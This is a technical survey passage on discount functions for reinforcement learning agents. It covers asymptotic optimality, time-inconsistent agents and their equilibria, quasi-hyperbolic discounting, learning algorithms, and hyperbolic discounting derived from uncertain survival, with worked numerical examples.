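A growing horizon also has a drawback when the set of environments is much larger. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate. They call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in each of these environments. A weakly asymptotically optimal policy only needs its average shortfall over time to go to zero, so it can keep exploring at a decreasing rate.

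No policy meets the strong standard for any computable discount rule. To meet it, a policy would have to stop exploring, and it might then never find a better option. No computable deterministic policy meets even the weak standard, because if a program can calculate the agent's next action, another program can simulate an environment that rewards only the other actions.

If the policy need not be computable, whether a weakly asymptotically optimal policy exists depends on the discounting. One exists for exponential discounting. It normally follows the best plan for the first listed environment that fits everything it has seen. At step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of about log n random actions. These bursts eventually become long enough to test any alternative within the agent's fixed horizon, but they take up a shrinking share of its time.

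For weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), no such policy exists. Suppose that in one environment the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 1/4. A second environment is the same, except that if the agent starts choosing "down" at age t and continues for t steps, "down" gives a reward of 1 from then on. The agent can only distinguish the two with tests that get longer as it ages. If it keeps running these tests in the first environment, each one reduces its average value so far by more than 1/64. If it stops, its value stays at least 1/8 below the best possible in some environment where only a later test would have revealed the higher reward.

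This is compatible with the self-optimising results because a finite ergodic environment doesn't require longer tests as the agent gets older. It also doesn't show that exponential discounters collect more reward, because each agent's optimum depends on its own discount weights. At γ = 0.9, a higher reward isn't worth pursuing if reaching it takes a thousand steps that each sacrifice some reward, so an agent that never looks for it can count as optimal. An agent stuck in a terrible situation also counts as optimal if nothing it could do would help.

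Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, so it fails the weak standard even with exponential weights. Lattimore and Hutter expect that adding bursts of exploration would fix this. They also expect their positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of age, but the result fails for Legg and Hutter's undiscounted alternative.

### Experiments with a Monte Carlo planner

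Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tried different discount rules in a working program. Their agent knew its environment exactly, so it had nothing to learn. It planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible continuations.

At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 and return to the start of a chain, or move one place along the chain for no reward. The sixth consecutive move along the chain gave a reward of 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the small reward earned 792, and an agent that always moved along the chain earned 33,000. Lamont and colleagues detected changes of plan by comparing each action with the one the agent had planned a step earlier.

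| Discount rule | Values tried | Behaviour | Changes of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ from 0.1 to 1.0 | Small rewards up to 0.4, a mixture at 0.5, large rewards from 0.6 | None |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + κ × delay) | κ from 1.0 to 3.0 | Small rewards up to 1.8, large rewards above | 200, all at κ = 1.8 |
| Power, 1/tᵝ | β = 1.01 | Small rewards for about 100 steps, then a mixture, then only large rewards | None |

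At κ = 1.8, the hyperbolic agent planned at every step to take one more small reward and then start along the chain, but it never started. The power agent earned 15,412 in total and moved from small rewards to large ones without departing from the previous step's plan.

The stated formulas don't produce these patterns, though the patterns look like what the theory predicts. At κ = 1.8, the large reward has a weight of 0.1 at the start of the chain, so it is worth 100, while six small rewards are worth about 8. Taking one small reward first would give 4 + 85 = 89, so the agent should not put off starting. A higher κ also means steeper discounting, which should make the agent less willing to wait, not more. The power agent should have gone for the large reward from the first step, when it was worth 164 and six small rewards were worth about 10. Even the exponential agent should have done so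 at γ = 0.4, where the values are 10.2 and 6.6.

The program may have used different weights, or its planner may have estimated values badly. For power weights, Lamont and colleagues had to raise the number of simulations from 10,000 to 100,000 and cut the planner's look-ahead from 10 steps to 7. A 7-step look-ahead omits nearly all of the future that an agent with β = 1.01 cares about. The experiment illustrates procrastination and growing patience, but it is weak evidence about which discount rules cause them.

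### A universal agent that doesn't model its environment

AIXI needs a model of its environment to plan. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that instead learns to predict its own return, the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps. It makes this prediction for each available action, given everything that has happened so far. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally takes a random one.

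Kim and Lee prove that, with exponential discounting and suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen tolerance ε of the best possible value. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result because AIQI can remain slightly below the best value forever and never stops exploring at random.

The settings depend heavily on γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is a tenth of the highest possible value, the theorem requires H to be at least 66 and the share of random actions to be at most 0.1 percent at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, H must be at least 917 and the share at most 0.01 percent.

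The proof also assumes that AIQI's list of possible predictors includes the correct one for its own behaviour, which is difficult to arrange because that behaviour depends on the list. Unlike AIXI, AIQI is not always self-optimising. If it learns from another policy's actions, it may predict that policy's returns instead of its own.

Kim and Lee extend their results to weights that fall faster than exponentially. Power weights fall more slowly, so the extension doesn't cover them. A likely reason is that AIQI has to wait H steps to check a prediction, and no fixed H is long enough for a horizon that keeps growing. Weights such as 0.9 to the power t² fall fast enough and are time consistent, but an agent that uses them becomes less patient as it gets older.

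## What agents with inconsistent discounting do

If an agent's lists of weights at different ages are not proportional, it will change its plans in some environment. Its behavior there depends on whether it foresees the change and whether it can prevent it.

### Naive, committed and sophisticated agents

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates inconsistent discounting with a gym membership. The agent discounts hyperbolically, giving weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to rewards that arrive now, one step later and two steps later. It can buy a membership for a reward of −1 or go home for 0. After buying, it can either go home for 0 or exercise for −16 and receive a reward of 30 one step later.

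At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is the best plan. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. It helps to treat the agent at each step as a separate self with its own weights. The agent can respond to the conflict between its selves in three ways:

- A naive agent makes the best plan by its current weights, takes the first action and then plans again. It buys the membership and goes home. By the first self's weights, this is worth −1.
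- A committed agent makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it. It buys the membership and exercises, which is worth 1. Skalse and Abate call its policy resolute.
- A sophisticated agent takes the best action given what its later selves will actually do. It foresees that it would not exercise, so it goes home without buying, which is worth 0.

Skalse and Abate prove that all three agents follow the same policies under exponential discounting, so the distinction between them doesn't matter for most work in reinforcement learning.

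A committed agent needs some way to bind its later selves. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning because the temptation will be stronger in the evening. A naive agent has no reason to do this, because it expects to follow its plan anyway. A committed agent may also need a clock. Because the agent counts every delay from the start, its best action in a state can depend on how long it took to get there.

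### What each response costs

The earlier example of an agent that keeps putting off a growing reward is more extreme. Suppose acting earns a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, and the agent counts only rewards at the current step and the next. A naive agent always plans to act at the next step, so it never acts and gets no reward.

A committed agent keeps to its first plan and takes the 2/3 at step 2. A sophisticated agent considers what its next self will do. If the next self will take its reward, the present self does better to wait, because that reward is larger. If the next self will wait, the present self should take its own reward now, because any later reward is beyond its horizon. The selves must therefore alternate, so either the odd-numbered selves take the reward and the agent gets 1/2, or the even-numbered selves do and it gets 2/3.

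Lattimore and Hutter think game-playing programs with a fixed look-ahead rarely go this wrong, presumably because few games have rewards that keep growing like this.

In the next example, the agent can take 4 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and stop, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. The first self gives these three steps the weights 2, 1 and 2. The second self gives steps 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1.

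The sophisticated agent solves this by backward induction, working out the last choice first. For the second self, taking 3 immediately is worth 3 × 3 = 9, and taking 1 and then 3 is worth 3 + 3 = 6, so it would take the 3. For the first self, continuing is therefore worth 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and taking the 4 is worth 2 × 4 = 8, so it takes the 4. It would prefer to get 1, then 1, then 3, which is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9, but its second self would not carry out that plan. A naive agent starts the plan, then takes the 3 at the second step, and so gets an outcome worth only 5 to its first self.

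In these two examples, the agent's list of weights can have any shape. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that always discount exponentially, but with a discount factor γ that changes over time. Suppose γ is 0.95 at step 0 and 0.75 at step 1, and the agent must choose at step 1 between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. At step 0, these are worth 85.7 and 89.6, so the agent prefers the 110. At step 1, they are worth 56.3 and 46.4, so it takes the 100.

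Foresight alone does not help here, because the agent's first self has no decision to make. A sophisticated agent would give up as much as 3.9 of immediate reward to remove the reward of 100 from the later choice, if it could, while a naive agent would give up nothing.

| Environment | Naive | Committed | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym membership | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 or 2/3 |
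| 4 or continue | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 100 or 110 | 85.7 | 89.6 | 85.7 |

All values use the first self's weights.

At step 0, the agent in Gan and colleagues' model knows that its discount factor will change, but it does not include the change when it weights future rewards. Its preferences at step 0 therefore differ from those it knows it will have later.

Foresight can also lead an agent to take an action it would not choose with either discount factor fixed. In another example from Gan and colleagues, the first self has γ = 0.1 and all later selves have γ = 0.8. With γ fixed at 0.1, the agent would stay in its starting state, and with γ fixed at 0.8, it would move to a second state. When γ changes, the first self knows that the next self will make that move, which gives no reward at first. It therefore chooses a third state, which gives a reward of 4 immediately and 3 at every later step.

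### Equilibria between an agent's selves

The sophisticated agent's policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game in which each self makes one move. After any history, no self can get a higher value, measured with its own weights, by changing only its own action while the others follow the policy. This includes histories that never occur. In the example with the 4, the second self never gets to choose, but the first self takes the 4 because of what the second self would do.

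If the task ends after a known number of steps, backward induction finds an equilibrium. An endless task has no last self to start from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations and rewards in the distant future eventually stop mattering. The proof has three steps:

1. Set all rewards after some step T to zero. Backward induction then gives an equilibrium for the shortened task.
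2. Do this for every T. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these equilibria share the same one. Among those, infinitely many also agree on the actions at step 2, and so on. This defines a limiting policy for the endless task.
3. Suppose some self could gain by deviating from the limiting policy. For a large enough T, rewards after T are too small to cancel that gain, so the self could also gain in the shortened task. This contradicts step 1.

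In the waiting example, the last self before the cut-off takes its reward, the one before it waits, and the selves keep alternating back to the first. The selves that take their reward are therefore the even-numbered ones when T is even and the odd-numbered ones when T is odd. As T grows, the equilibrium of the shortened task keeps switching between these two patterns, each of which is an equilibrium of the endless task.

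Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose between these two equilibria because it moves first. It should wait, since the second self then takes 2/3. But the second self could make the same argument and wait for the third self to take 3/4. If every self reasons this way, the agent waits forever, as a naive agent does. Lattimore and Hutter leave open which equilibrium is rational to play and consider this another reason to give agents consistent weights.

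A tie can produce several equilibria even in a short task. Suppose exercising costs 15 instead of 16 in the gym example. After buying, the agent is indifferent between exercising and going home, since −15 + 30/2 = 0. The first self prefers that the later self exercise, because buying is then worth 1.5, compared with −1 if the later self goes home. Buying and exercising is therefore one equilibrium, and staying away from the gym is another.

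An even mixture of these two policies is not an equilibrium. If the later self exercises half the time, buying is worth 0.25, so the first self should always buy. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with hyperbolic discounting. As a result, giving each action a single score cannot identify all the sophisticated policies, although it can identify all the optimal policies under exponential discounting.

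### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter's proof does not give a method for finding an equilibrium in an endless task, but Gan and colleagues give one for agents whose discount factor converges over time. The set of best policies changes at only finitely many values of the discount factor γ. If the limit is not one of these values, all selves after some step T have the same best policies. The algorithm assigns one of these policies to all of those selves and uses backward induction for the selves before T. It must evaluate the later selves' behaviour separately for each earlier self, using that self's discount factor, so the amount of computation grows with the square of T.

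This is slow if T is very large. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in time exponential in the length of the input, so no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time. For a constant γ, polynomial-time algorithms exist.

The problem is this hard even when γ is constant until step T and 0 afterwards. The proof adds an exit to every state, with a large immediate reward and a heavy penalty one step later. Selves that care about the next step avoid the exit, but the first self with γ = 0 takes it. The earlier selves therefore face an ordinary decision problem with a deadline. Mahsa Shirmohammadi and colleagues showed in 2019 that finding the best first action in such a problem is this hard.

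The hardness result depends on measuring the problem's length with T written in binary. A trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write, but backward induction needs at least a trillion rounds when T is that large. The hardness disappears if T is written as T separate marks instead. The theorem is therefore no obstacle for an agent whose discount factor changes after a few hundred steps.

Gan and colleagues also consider approximate equilibria, in which no self can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. These exist even if γ converges to a value where policies tie. The algorithm finds one by picking a time after which γ barely changes, treating γ as constant from then on, and working backwards from that time.

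How long this takes depends on how fast γ settles. For ten states, rewards between −1 and 1, a limit below 0.9 and ε = 0.1, γ must stay within 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of its value at T. T = 22 is enough if the distance from γ to its limit after t steps is 2⁻ᵗ, but T is about 4 million if that distance is 1/t. Allowing a small error doesn't help much when γ changes only once, at a very distant step, because the algorithm still has to work back from that step.

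### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Economists often replace hyperbolic weights with a simpler set that also favours the present:

1, σγ, σγ², σγ³, …

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1, and the rule is called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A lower σ makes the agent favor the present step more strongly over all later ones. From the next step onwards, the weights fall by the same factor γ each time, so the agent's selves disagree only about how much the present matters compared with everything later.

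To write down the three responses, let V*(s) be the best ordinary discounted return from state s with discount factor γ, V^π(s) be the return of a policy π from s with the same γ, and s' be the next state.

- The naive agent maximises r + σγE[V*(s')] at every step, as though its later selves would have no special preference for their own present.
- The committed agent maximises the same expression at the first step. After that, it follows the ordinary best policy for γ.
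- The sophisticated agent follows a policy π whose every action maximises r + σγE[V^π(s')].

The committed agent's rule is this simple because the first self's weights on all later rewards contain the same factor σ, so it ranks later plans as an agent discounting by γ alone would. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) proves this result and uses it to design an algorithm that learns the policy from experience, without a model of the environment.

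A sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one. Suppose σ = 1/2 and γ = 1, so that a later reward counts half as much as an immediate one, and the agent can take only one reward: 4 at step 1, 7 at step 2, 12 at step 3 or 20 at step 4. The naive agent passes up the 4 and the 7 because it plans to take the 20, which is worth 10 to it before step 4. At step 3, it takes the 12 instead. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 12 at step 3. At step 2, that 12 would be worth only 6, so it would take the 7. At step 1, that 7 is worth only 3.5, so it takes the 4. By the weights the agent uses at step 1, the naive agent gets 6 and the sophisticated agent gets 4.

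Naive and sophisticated agents can also be hard to tell apart. In the investment model of *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024), both kinds of investor aim for the same distribution of returns in every period, while a committed investor's target changes. The sophisticated investor acts exactly like a naive one with a different value of σ.

### Learning an equilibrium by policy iteration

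For an ordinary decision problem, policy iteration alternates between working out how good the current policy is and choosing better actions. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, adapt this method to sophisticated agents. They first give the agent a small bonus for acting randomly, equal to λ times the entropy of its choice, which is a measure of randomness. Their algorithm then works as follows:

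1. Start with a guess of the continuation value, which is how much the later selves' behaviour is worth to the present self from each possible next state.
2. Score each action by adding its immediate reward to the expected continuation value. Choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(score/λ), so better actions are more likely.
3. Assume that all later selves follow this new policy, and recalculate the continuation value with the present self's weights.
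4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the continuation value stops changing.

If the process settles, the policy is the present self's best response to later selves who follow the same policy, so it is an equilibrium of the problem with the bonus. A smaller λ brings the policy closer to an equilibrium of the original problem.

Cao and Wang prove that the process settles if discounting is strong enough. They consider discount functions that are averages of exponential ones, with no factor above ρ₀. With constants C₀ and C₁ that depend on the environment, and some further conditions on rewards and transitions, the requirements are

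ρ₀C₀ < 1 and θ = ρ₀C₁ / (λ(1 − ρ₀C₀)) < 1

Each round then multiplies the remaining error by at most θ, and the problem with the bonus has only one equilibrium. After n rounds, the most that any self could gain by deviating in the original problem is at most proportional to

λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θⁿ⁻¹ × (initial error)

More rounds shrink the second term but not the first. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the first term from 0.33 to 0.056, but it also makes θ ten times larger, which may break the requirement that θ is below 1.

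In a test with six states, λ = 2.5 and weights of ½ × 0.85ᵏ + ½ × 0.10ᵏ for a delay of k steps, the change between rounds shrank exponentially. Cao and Wang also give an example in which the algorithm never settles. Its weights are ½ × 0.99ᵏ + ½ × 0.01ᵏ, or 1, 0.50, 0.49 and so on, which are very close to quasi-hyperbolic weights with σ = 1/2. The agent loses 2 for every step it spends in a bad state, and it can leave permanently by losing another 4.

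Without the bonus for randomness, leaving now carries a penalty of 6, while waiting one step and then leaving carries a penalty of 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. The committed agent waits one step and leaves, but the naive agent makes the same plan again at every step and so never leaves. Under the weights it used at the first step, its total penalty is about 101.

The present self prefers to wait if every later self will leave, and to leave if every later self will wait, so neither always leaving nor always waiting is an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the agent leaves only at every third step. In another, which does not depend on the date, each self leaves with a probability of about 0.485. The expected cost of waiting is then 6, the same as the cost of leaving, so the present self is indifferent between the two.

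The algorithm searches for a rule that ignores the date, but it keeps overshooting this second equilibrium. If later selves will leave, the present self does better to wait, but once waiting becomes the rule for later selves, the present self does better to leave. With λ = 0.01 and an initial guess of 0, the continuation value of the bad state goes to −82 and then alternates between values near −3.04 and −51. The equilibrium value is about −4, but near it each round makes the error more than ten times larger. The algorithm can therefore fail to find an equilibrium even when it is the only one of its kind.

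A fixed end date can prevent such cycles. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, study continuous-time problems that have one, in which the agent controls the average direction of a random process but not the size of its fluctuations. They prove that policy iteration converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium from any sufficiently smooth starting guess. Their proof shows that the results of successive rounds get ever closer together. The usual proof doesn't work here because it requires each new policy to be at least as good as the last, and the agent's selves disagree about which policies are better.

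In discrete time, a deadline helps because the last self's best action does not depend on the other selves. The first round therefore finds that action, the second round finds the second-last self's best action, and so on back to the first self.

These methods need a model of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that learns from experience instead and tests it on an inventory problem. The paper proves that if the algorithm converges, it reaches an equilibrium, but not that it always converges. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (Guo, Huang and Yu, 2026) avoids the bonus for randomness by alternating between two stages. The first stage holds fixed a set of functions that describe how the agent's different selves value the future, which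 leaves an ordinary problem that a standard learning method can handle. The second stage updates those functions for the new policy, and the paper proves that this stage converges under certain assumptions.

In one test on a portfolio problem with non-exponential discounting, the learned policy closely matched the known equilibrium, but the results varied more from run to run than with exponential discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* applies deep learning to agents that discount hyperbolically.

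### Whether such an agent has one objective

A committed agent has one objective in the ordinary sense, since it always ranks plans by its first list of weights. A naive agent changes its ranking over time. A sophisticated agent's lists also conflict, but it follows a single policy that none of its selves wants to abandon. Perhaps that policy maximises some compromise between the conflicting lists.

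Lattimore and Hutter prove that it need not. In their example, the agent goes left or right at random at step 1. On the left, it faces the earlier choice one step later, and can either take a reward of 4 at step 2 or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can either take 3 at step 3 and stop, or take 1 at step 3 and 3 at step 4. The right side is identical except that the reward for stopping at step 3 is 1 instead of 3. At step 2, the agent weights steps 2, 3 and 4 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 3, it weights steps 3 and 4 by 3 and 1.

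On the left, the self at step 3 would take the 3 and stop, so the self at step 2 takes the 4, as before. On the right, the self at step 3 would continue, so the self at step 2 can follow its favourite plan of 1, 1 and 3. The agent therefore chooses 4 over the sequence 1, 1, 3 on the left and does the opposite on the right, although both options are available on both sides. No single list of weights makes each option strictly better than the other.

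A list that gives the two equal value, such as 3, 3 and 2 for the last three steps, could still produce this behaviour if the agent broke ties in the right way. Raising the 4 on the right to 4.2 rules this out. The equilibrium stays the same because 2 × 4.2 is still less than 9. But under a single list, the value of 1, 1, 3 would now have to be at most 4 times the weight of step 2 and also at least 4.2 times that weight. This is possible only if the list gives no weight to any of these steps.

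The agent's choice depends on a reward it never collects, because that reward would tempt a later self. The choice makes sense as a strategy for dealing with someone with different aims, but not as the pursuit of a fixed ranking of reward sequences.

One could reply that the agent does have a single objective, which we are describing in the wrong terms. A person who wants, every day, to start a diet tomorrow has the same attitude each day, although the date changes. Similarly, Gan and colleagues point out that a hyperbolic agent uses the same sequence of weights whenever it plans. Its objective could always be to maximise reward weighted by distance from the present.

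This is a fair description of agents with sliding discounting, but it does not cover an agent whose γ falls from 0.95 to 0.75, because that agent's weights change even when counted from the present. It also doesn't determine what the agent should do. The naive, committed and sophisticated agents in the gym example have the same hyperbolic weights and rewards, yet each acts differently. With exponential discounting, neither the choice of description nor the choice between the three responses matters, because the weights from any moment are proportional to those from any other.

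The agent's selves can also want different outcomes even when the description is constant. With the original cost of 16, the first self in the gym example would pay up to 1 for a contract that forces it to exercise. After buying the membership, the second self would pay up to 1 to get out of that contract.

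## Discounting that comes from uncertain survival or from several objectives

The agent in the gym example discounts hyperbolically by assumption. Hyperbolic weights can also come from averaging exponential ones. An agent may average over beliefs because it is unsure how likely it is to survive, or over objectives because it serves several people or goals with different discount factors. The arithmetic is nearly the same in both cases, but the agent can use evidence to revise its beliefs and not to decide how much influence each person should have.

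### Discounting as a belief about survival

Suppose an agent does not discount rewards, but at each step it has a probability of 1 − γ of breaking down permanently, whatever it does. It collects a reward t steps away only if it survives t steps, which has probability γᵗ. Its expected total reward is therefore r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted return of an agent that never breaks down. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, by William Fedus and colleagues, shows that this equality holds for every policy, so the two agents rank all policies the same way. The effective horizon is then the expected number of steps at which the agent collects a reward.

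Risks other than death can also be a reason to discount. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of an animal whose stored food may be stolen and a lender whose borrower may default. The lender should charge interest that matches the risk of default, even if the lender doesn't mind waiting.

Suppose the agent learns that its chance of surviving each step has risen from 0.9 to 0.99. Its horizon lengthens, but it still values the total reward it collects. When a designer imposed the same jump in γ without warning, an agent's plans became inconsistent. Here the agent changes its plan because of new information, which is compatible with time consistency.

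The two agents act alike only while their actions don't affect the risk. Suppose both receive a reward of 1 per step and can give up 5 for a repair that raises the chance of surviving each step from 0.9 to 0.99. The undiscounted agent expects to collect 10 without the repair and 100 with it, so it makes the repair. The other agent discounts future rewards but never breaks down, so it gains nothing from the repair. Fedus and colleagues note that in practice an agent's policy often determines how much danger it meets, and a single fixed γ can't represent that.

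### How an uncertain hazard gives a hyperbolic curve

A hazard rate λ is the risk of breaking down per unit of time. If λ is constant and known, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which equals the exponential discount factor γ^t with γ = e^(−λ). A γ of 0.9 corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.105.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asked what happens when the agent does not know λ. It should then average the survival curves, weighting each by how probable its hazard rate is. Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazard rates are the most likely and high ones become steadily less so. The average is

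∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. With k = 0.1, the chance of surviving 10 steps is 0.50, compared with 0.37 if the agent knew the hazard rate was 0.1. For 50 steps, the chances are 0.17 and 0.007. The average chance falls more slowly because an agent that lasts 50 steps is almost certainly in one of the safer environments.

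The shape of the discount curve depends on the agent's beliefs about the hazard rate. For example, if the agent believes every hazard rate between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight at delay t is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

Sozou wanted to explain why people in experiments discount as though the hazard falls with delay, though in this derivation the real hazard never falls. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that the explanation also doesn't involve impatience, since a delayed reward is worth just its size times the probability of getting it. The constant k then measures how risky the person thinks the world is.

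### Updating the curve and restarting it

An agent that has survived for s steps has learned something about its hazard rate, because high rates would probably have killed it already. Bayes' rule multiplies the original probability of each λ by the chance of surviving s steps at that rate:

e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λs) = e^(−λ(1/k + s))

The result is another exponential distribution, with the lower mean k/(1 + ks). Putting this mean into the hyperbolic formula gives the chance of surviving a further u steps:

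1/(1 + uk/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + u))

The right-hand side is the original weight for date s + u, multiplied by 1 + ks. That factor is the same for every future date, so the agent's new weights are proportional to its old ones. Its plans are therefore consistent, by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. This holds for any beliefs about the hazard, because the chance of reaching a later date given survival so far is the original chance of reaching that date divided by the chance of surviving so far.

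An agent becomes inconsistent if it restarts the curve, using the original k at every moment as though it had not yet survived anything. With k = 0.1, the two agents compare as follows:

| Steps survived | Mean hazard rate after updating | Chance of 10 more steps, updated | Chance of 10 more steps, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

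Fedus and colleagues illustrate the difference with a stranger who offers someone $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money now because the stranger may break the promise. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day, because a stranger who has kept a promise for 365 days will probably keep it for one more.

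Suppose the person uses k = 0.2 per day. Then $1.1 million tomorrow is worth about $917,000 today, so the person would rather take $1 million now, but for the distant pair they would rather wait. After 365 days without a broken promise, the updated k is about 0.003. The $1.1 million due a day later is then worth about $1.097 million, so the person still waits, as planned. Someone who restarts the curve at k = 0.2 would take the $1 million.

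Sozou's argument therefore explains why people answer differently about near and distant rewards, but not why they abandon a plan when its date arrives. A person who meets a new stranger every day could reasonably start with k = 0.2 each time, and would still never change plans about a particular stranger's offer. Explaining such reversals requires a further assumption. Fedus and colleagues mention that Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin derived them in 2005 from uncertainty about when rewards will arrive.

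### Learning values at many discount factors

The usual learning methods need a single γ, which hyperbolic discounting doesn't have. Fedus and colleagues get round this by running Sozou's average in terms of γ:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1)

When k = 1, w(γ) is 1 everywhere, so the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are the unweighted averages of γᵗ over all discount factors between 0 and 1. Weighting a policy's exponentially discounted values by w(γ) and integrating over γ gives its hyperbolic value. The program uses a shared neural network to learn values for a limited number of discount factors, then takes their weighted sum. The equation applies only when the policy is the same for every γ. If the value for each γ is instead based on the best actions for that γ, the sum mixes plans that a single agent can't all follow.

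They first tested the method in Pathworld, where an agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path a has a reward of a and takes a² steps. In each test the agent faces a constant hazard rate that it can't observe, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The true value of path a is therefore a/(1 + 0.05a²).

The best single discount factor tested, 0.975, leads the agent to a best path but misestimates the values of the others. With it, the agent values path 10 at about 0.8, lower than its estimate for path 1, although the true values are 1.67 for path 10 and 0.95 for path 1. An agent choosing between those two would pick the worse one. The squared error averaged over the paths was 0.566 at γ = 0.975 and at least 1.46 at the other four discount factors, compared with 0.002 for the hyperbolic estimate.

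That estimate used the correct k. The error was 0.493 when k was twice the correct value and 0.814 when it was half, which is worse than the error with exponential discounting at γ = 0.975. When the hazard rate came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic error was 0.235 and the lowest exponential error was 0.266. Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is preferable even when the agent's beliefs about the hazard are somewhat wrong, but these figures support that only when the exponential alternative uses a badly chosen γ. Pathworld also can't reveal inconsistency, because the agent makes only one decision.

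They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong program for learning Atari video games, and it improved the results in 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they trained another version that learned values for all the discount factors but chose its actions using only the largest. This version did nearly as well, so the improvement seems to come from the extra predictions, which help the network learn, rather than from acting on hyperbolic preferences. Atari games have little of the uncertain danger that would make such preferences useful.

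### A time-consistent version

Moghimi and colleagues object that the hyperbolic agent combines its values with the same weights at every step, so its objective "resets at every time step". In their version, the weight wᵢ on discount factor γᵢ changes with the time t since the start:

wᵢ,ₜ = wᵢγᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼγⱼᵗ

If the γᵢ are possible survival probabilities, this is Bayes' rule again, with each γᵢ gaining or losing weight according to how likely it made survival up to t. Moghimi and colleagues present the formula as a way to keep to the objective set at the start, as the committed agent does in the gym example, and their agent needs a clock for the same reason. An agent unsure of its survival probability would follow the same plan without commitment, just by updating its beliefs.

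They compared the two versions on 50 Atari games, using ten discount factors and k = 0.05. The consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 percent. Part of this improvement came from its access to the clock. When they gave the inconsistent agent the time as well, the consistent one still did better in 33 games, but the median improvement fell to 8 percent.

Even that remaining gap may not be due to consistency itself. Under hyperbolic weights with k = 0.05, the weight of the next step relative to the current one rises from 0.952 at the start to 0.992 at step 100. The consistent agent follows this rise, while the other always acts as if it were at the start, so the consistent agent is much more far-sighted for most of a game. It also beat an agent that used the largest discount factor throughout, in 36 games and by a median of 17 percent, but that agent had no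 clock. Each result comes from only three training runs per game, each a fifth of the standard length.

### When the average runs over people

Suppose an agent serves two people who will share every reward. Ann discounts at 0.5 and Ben at 0.9, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight. It adds up their discounted returns, so a reward at step t has a weight of ½ × 0.5ᵗ + ½ × 0.9ᵗ. The weights for steps 0 to 4 are 1, 0.7, 0.53, 0.427 and 0.359. The ratio of each weight to the previous one rises from 0.7 to about 0.84 over these steps, and it also rises over time in hyperbolic discounting.

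Suppose the agent must choose between a reward of 0.8 at step 3 and a reward of 1 at step 4. At step 0 these are worth 0.342 and 0.359, so it plans to wait. To keep to this plan at step 3, the agent must weight Ann and Ben in the ratio 0.5³ to 0.9³, or about 15 percent to 85 percent. The later reward is then worth 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.84, which is more than 0.8. If the agent returns to equal weights, the later reward is worth 0.7, so it takes the 0.8.

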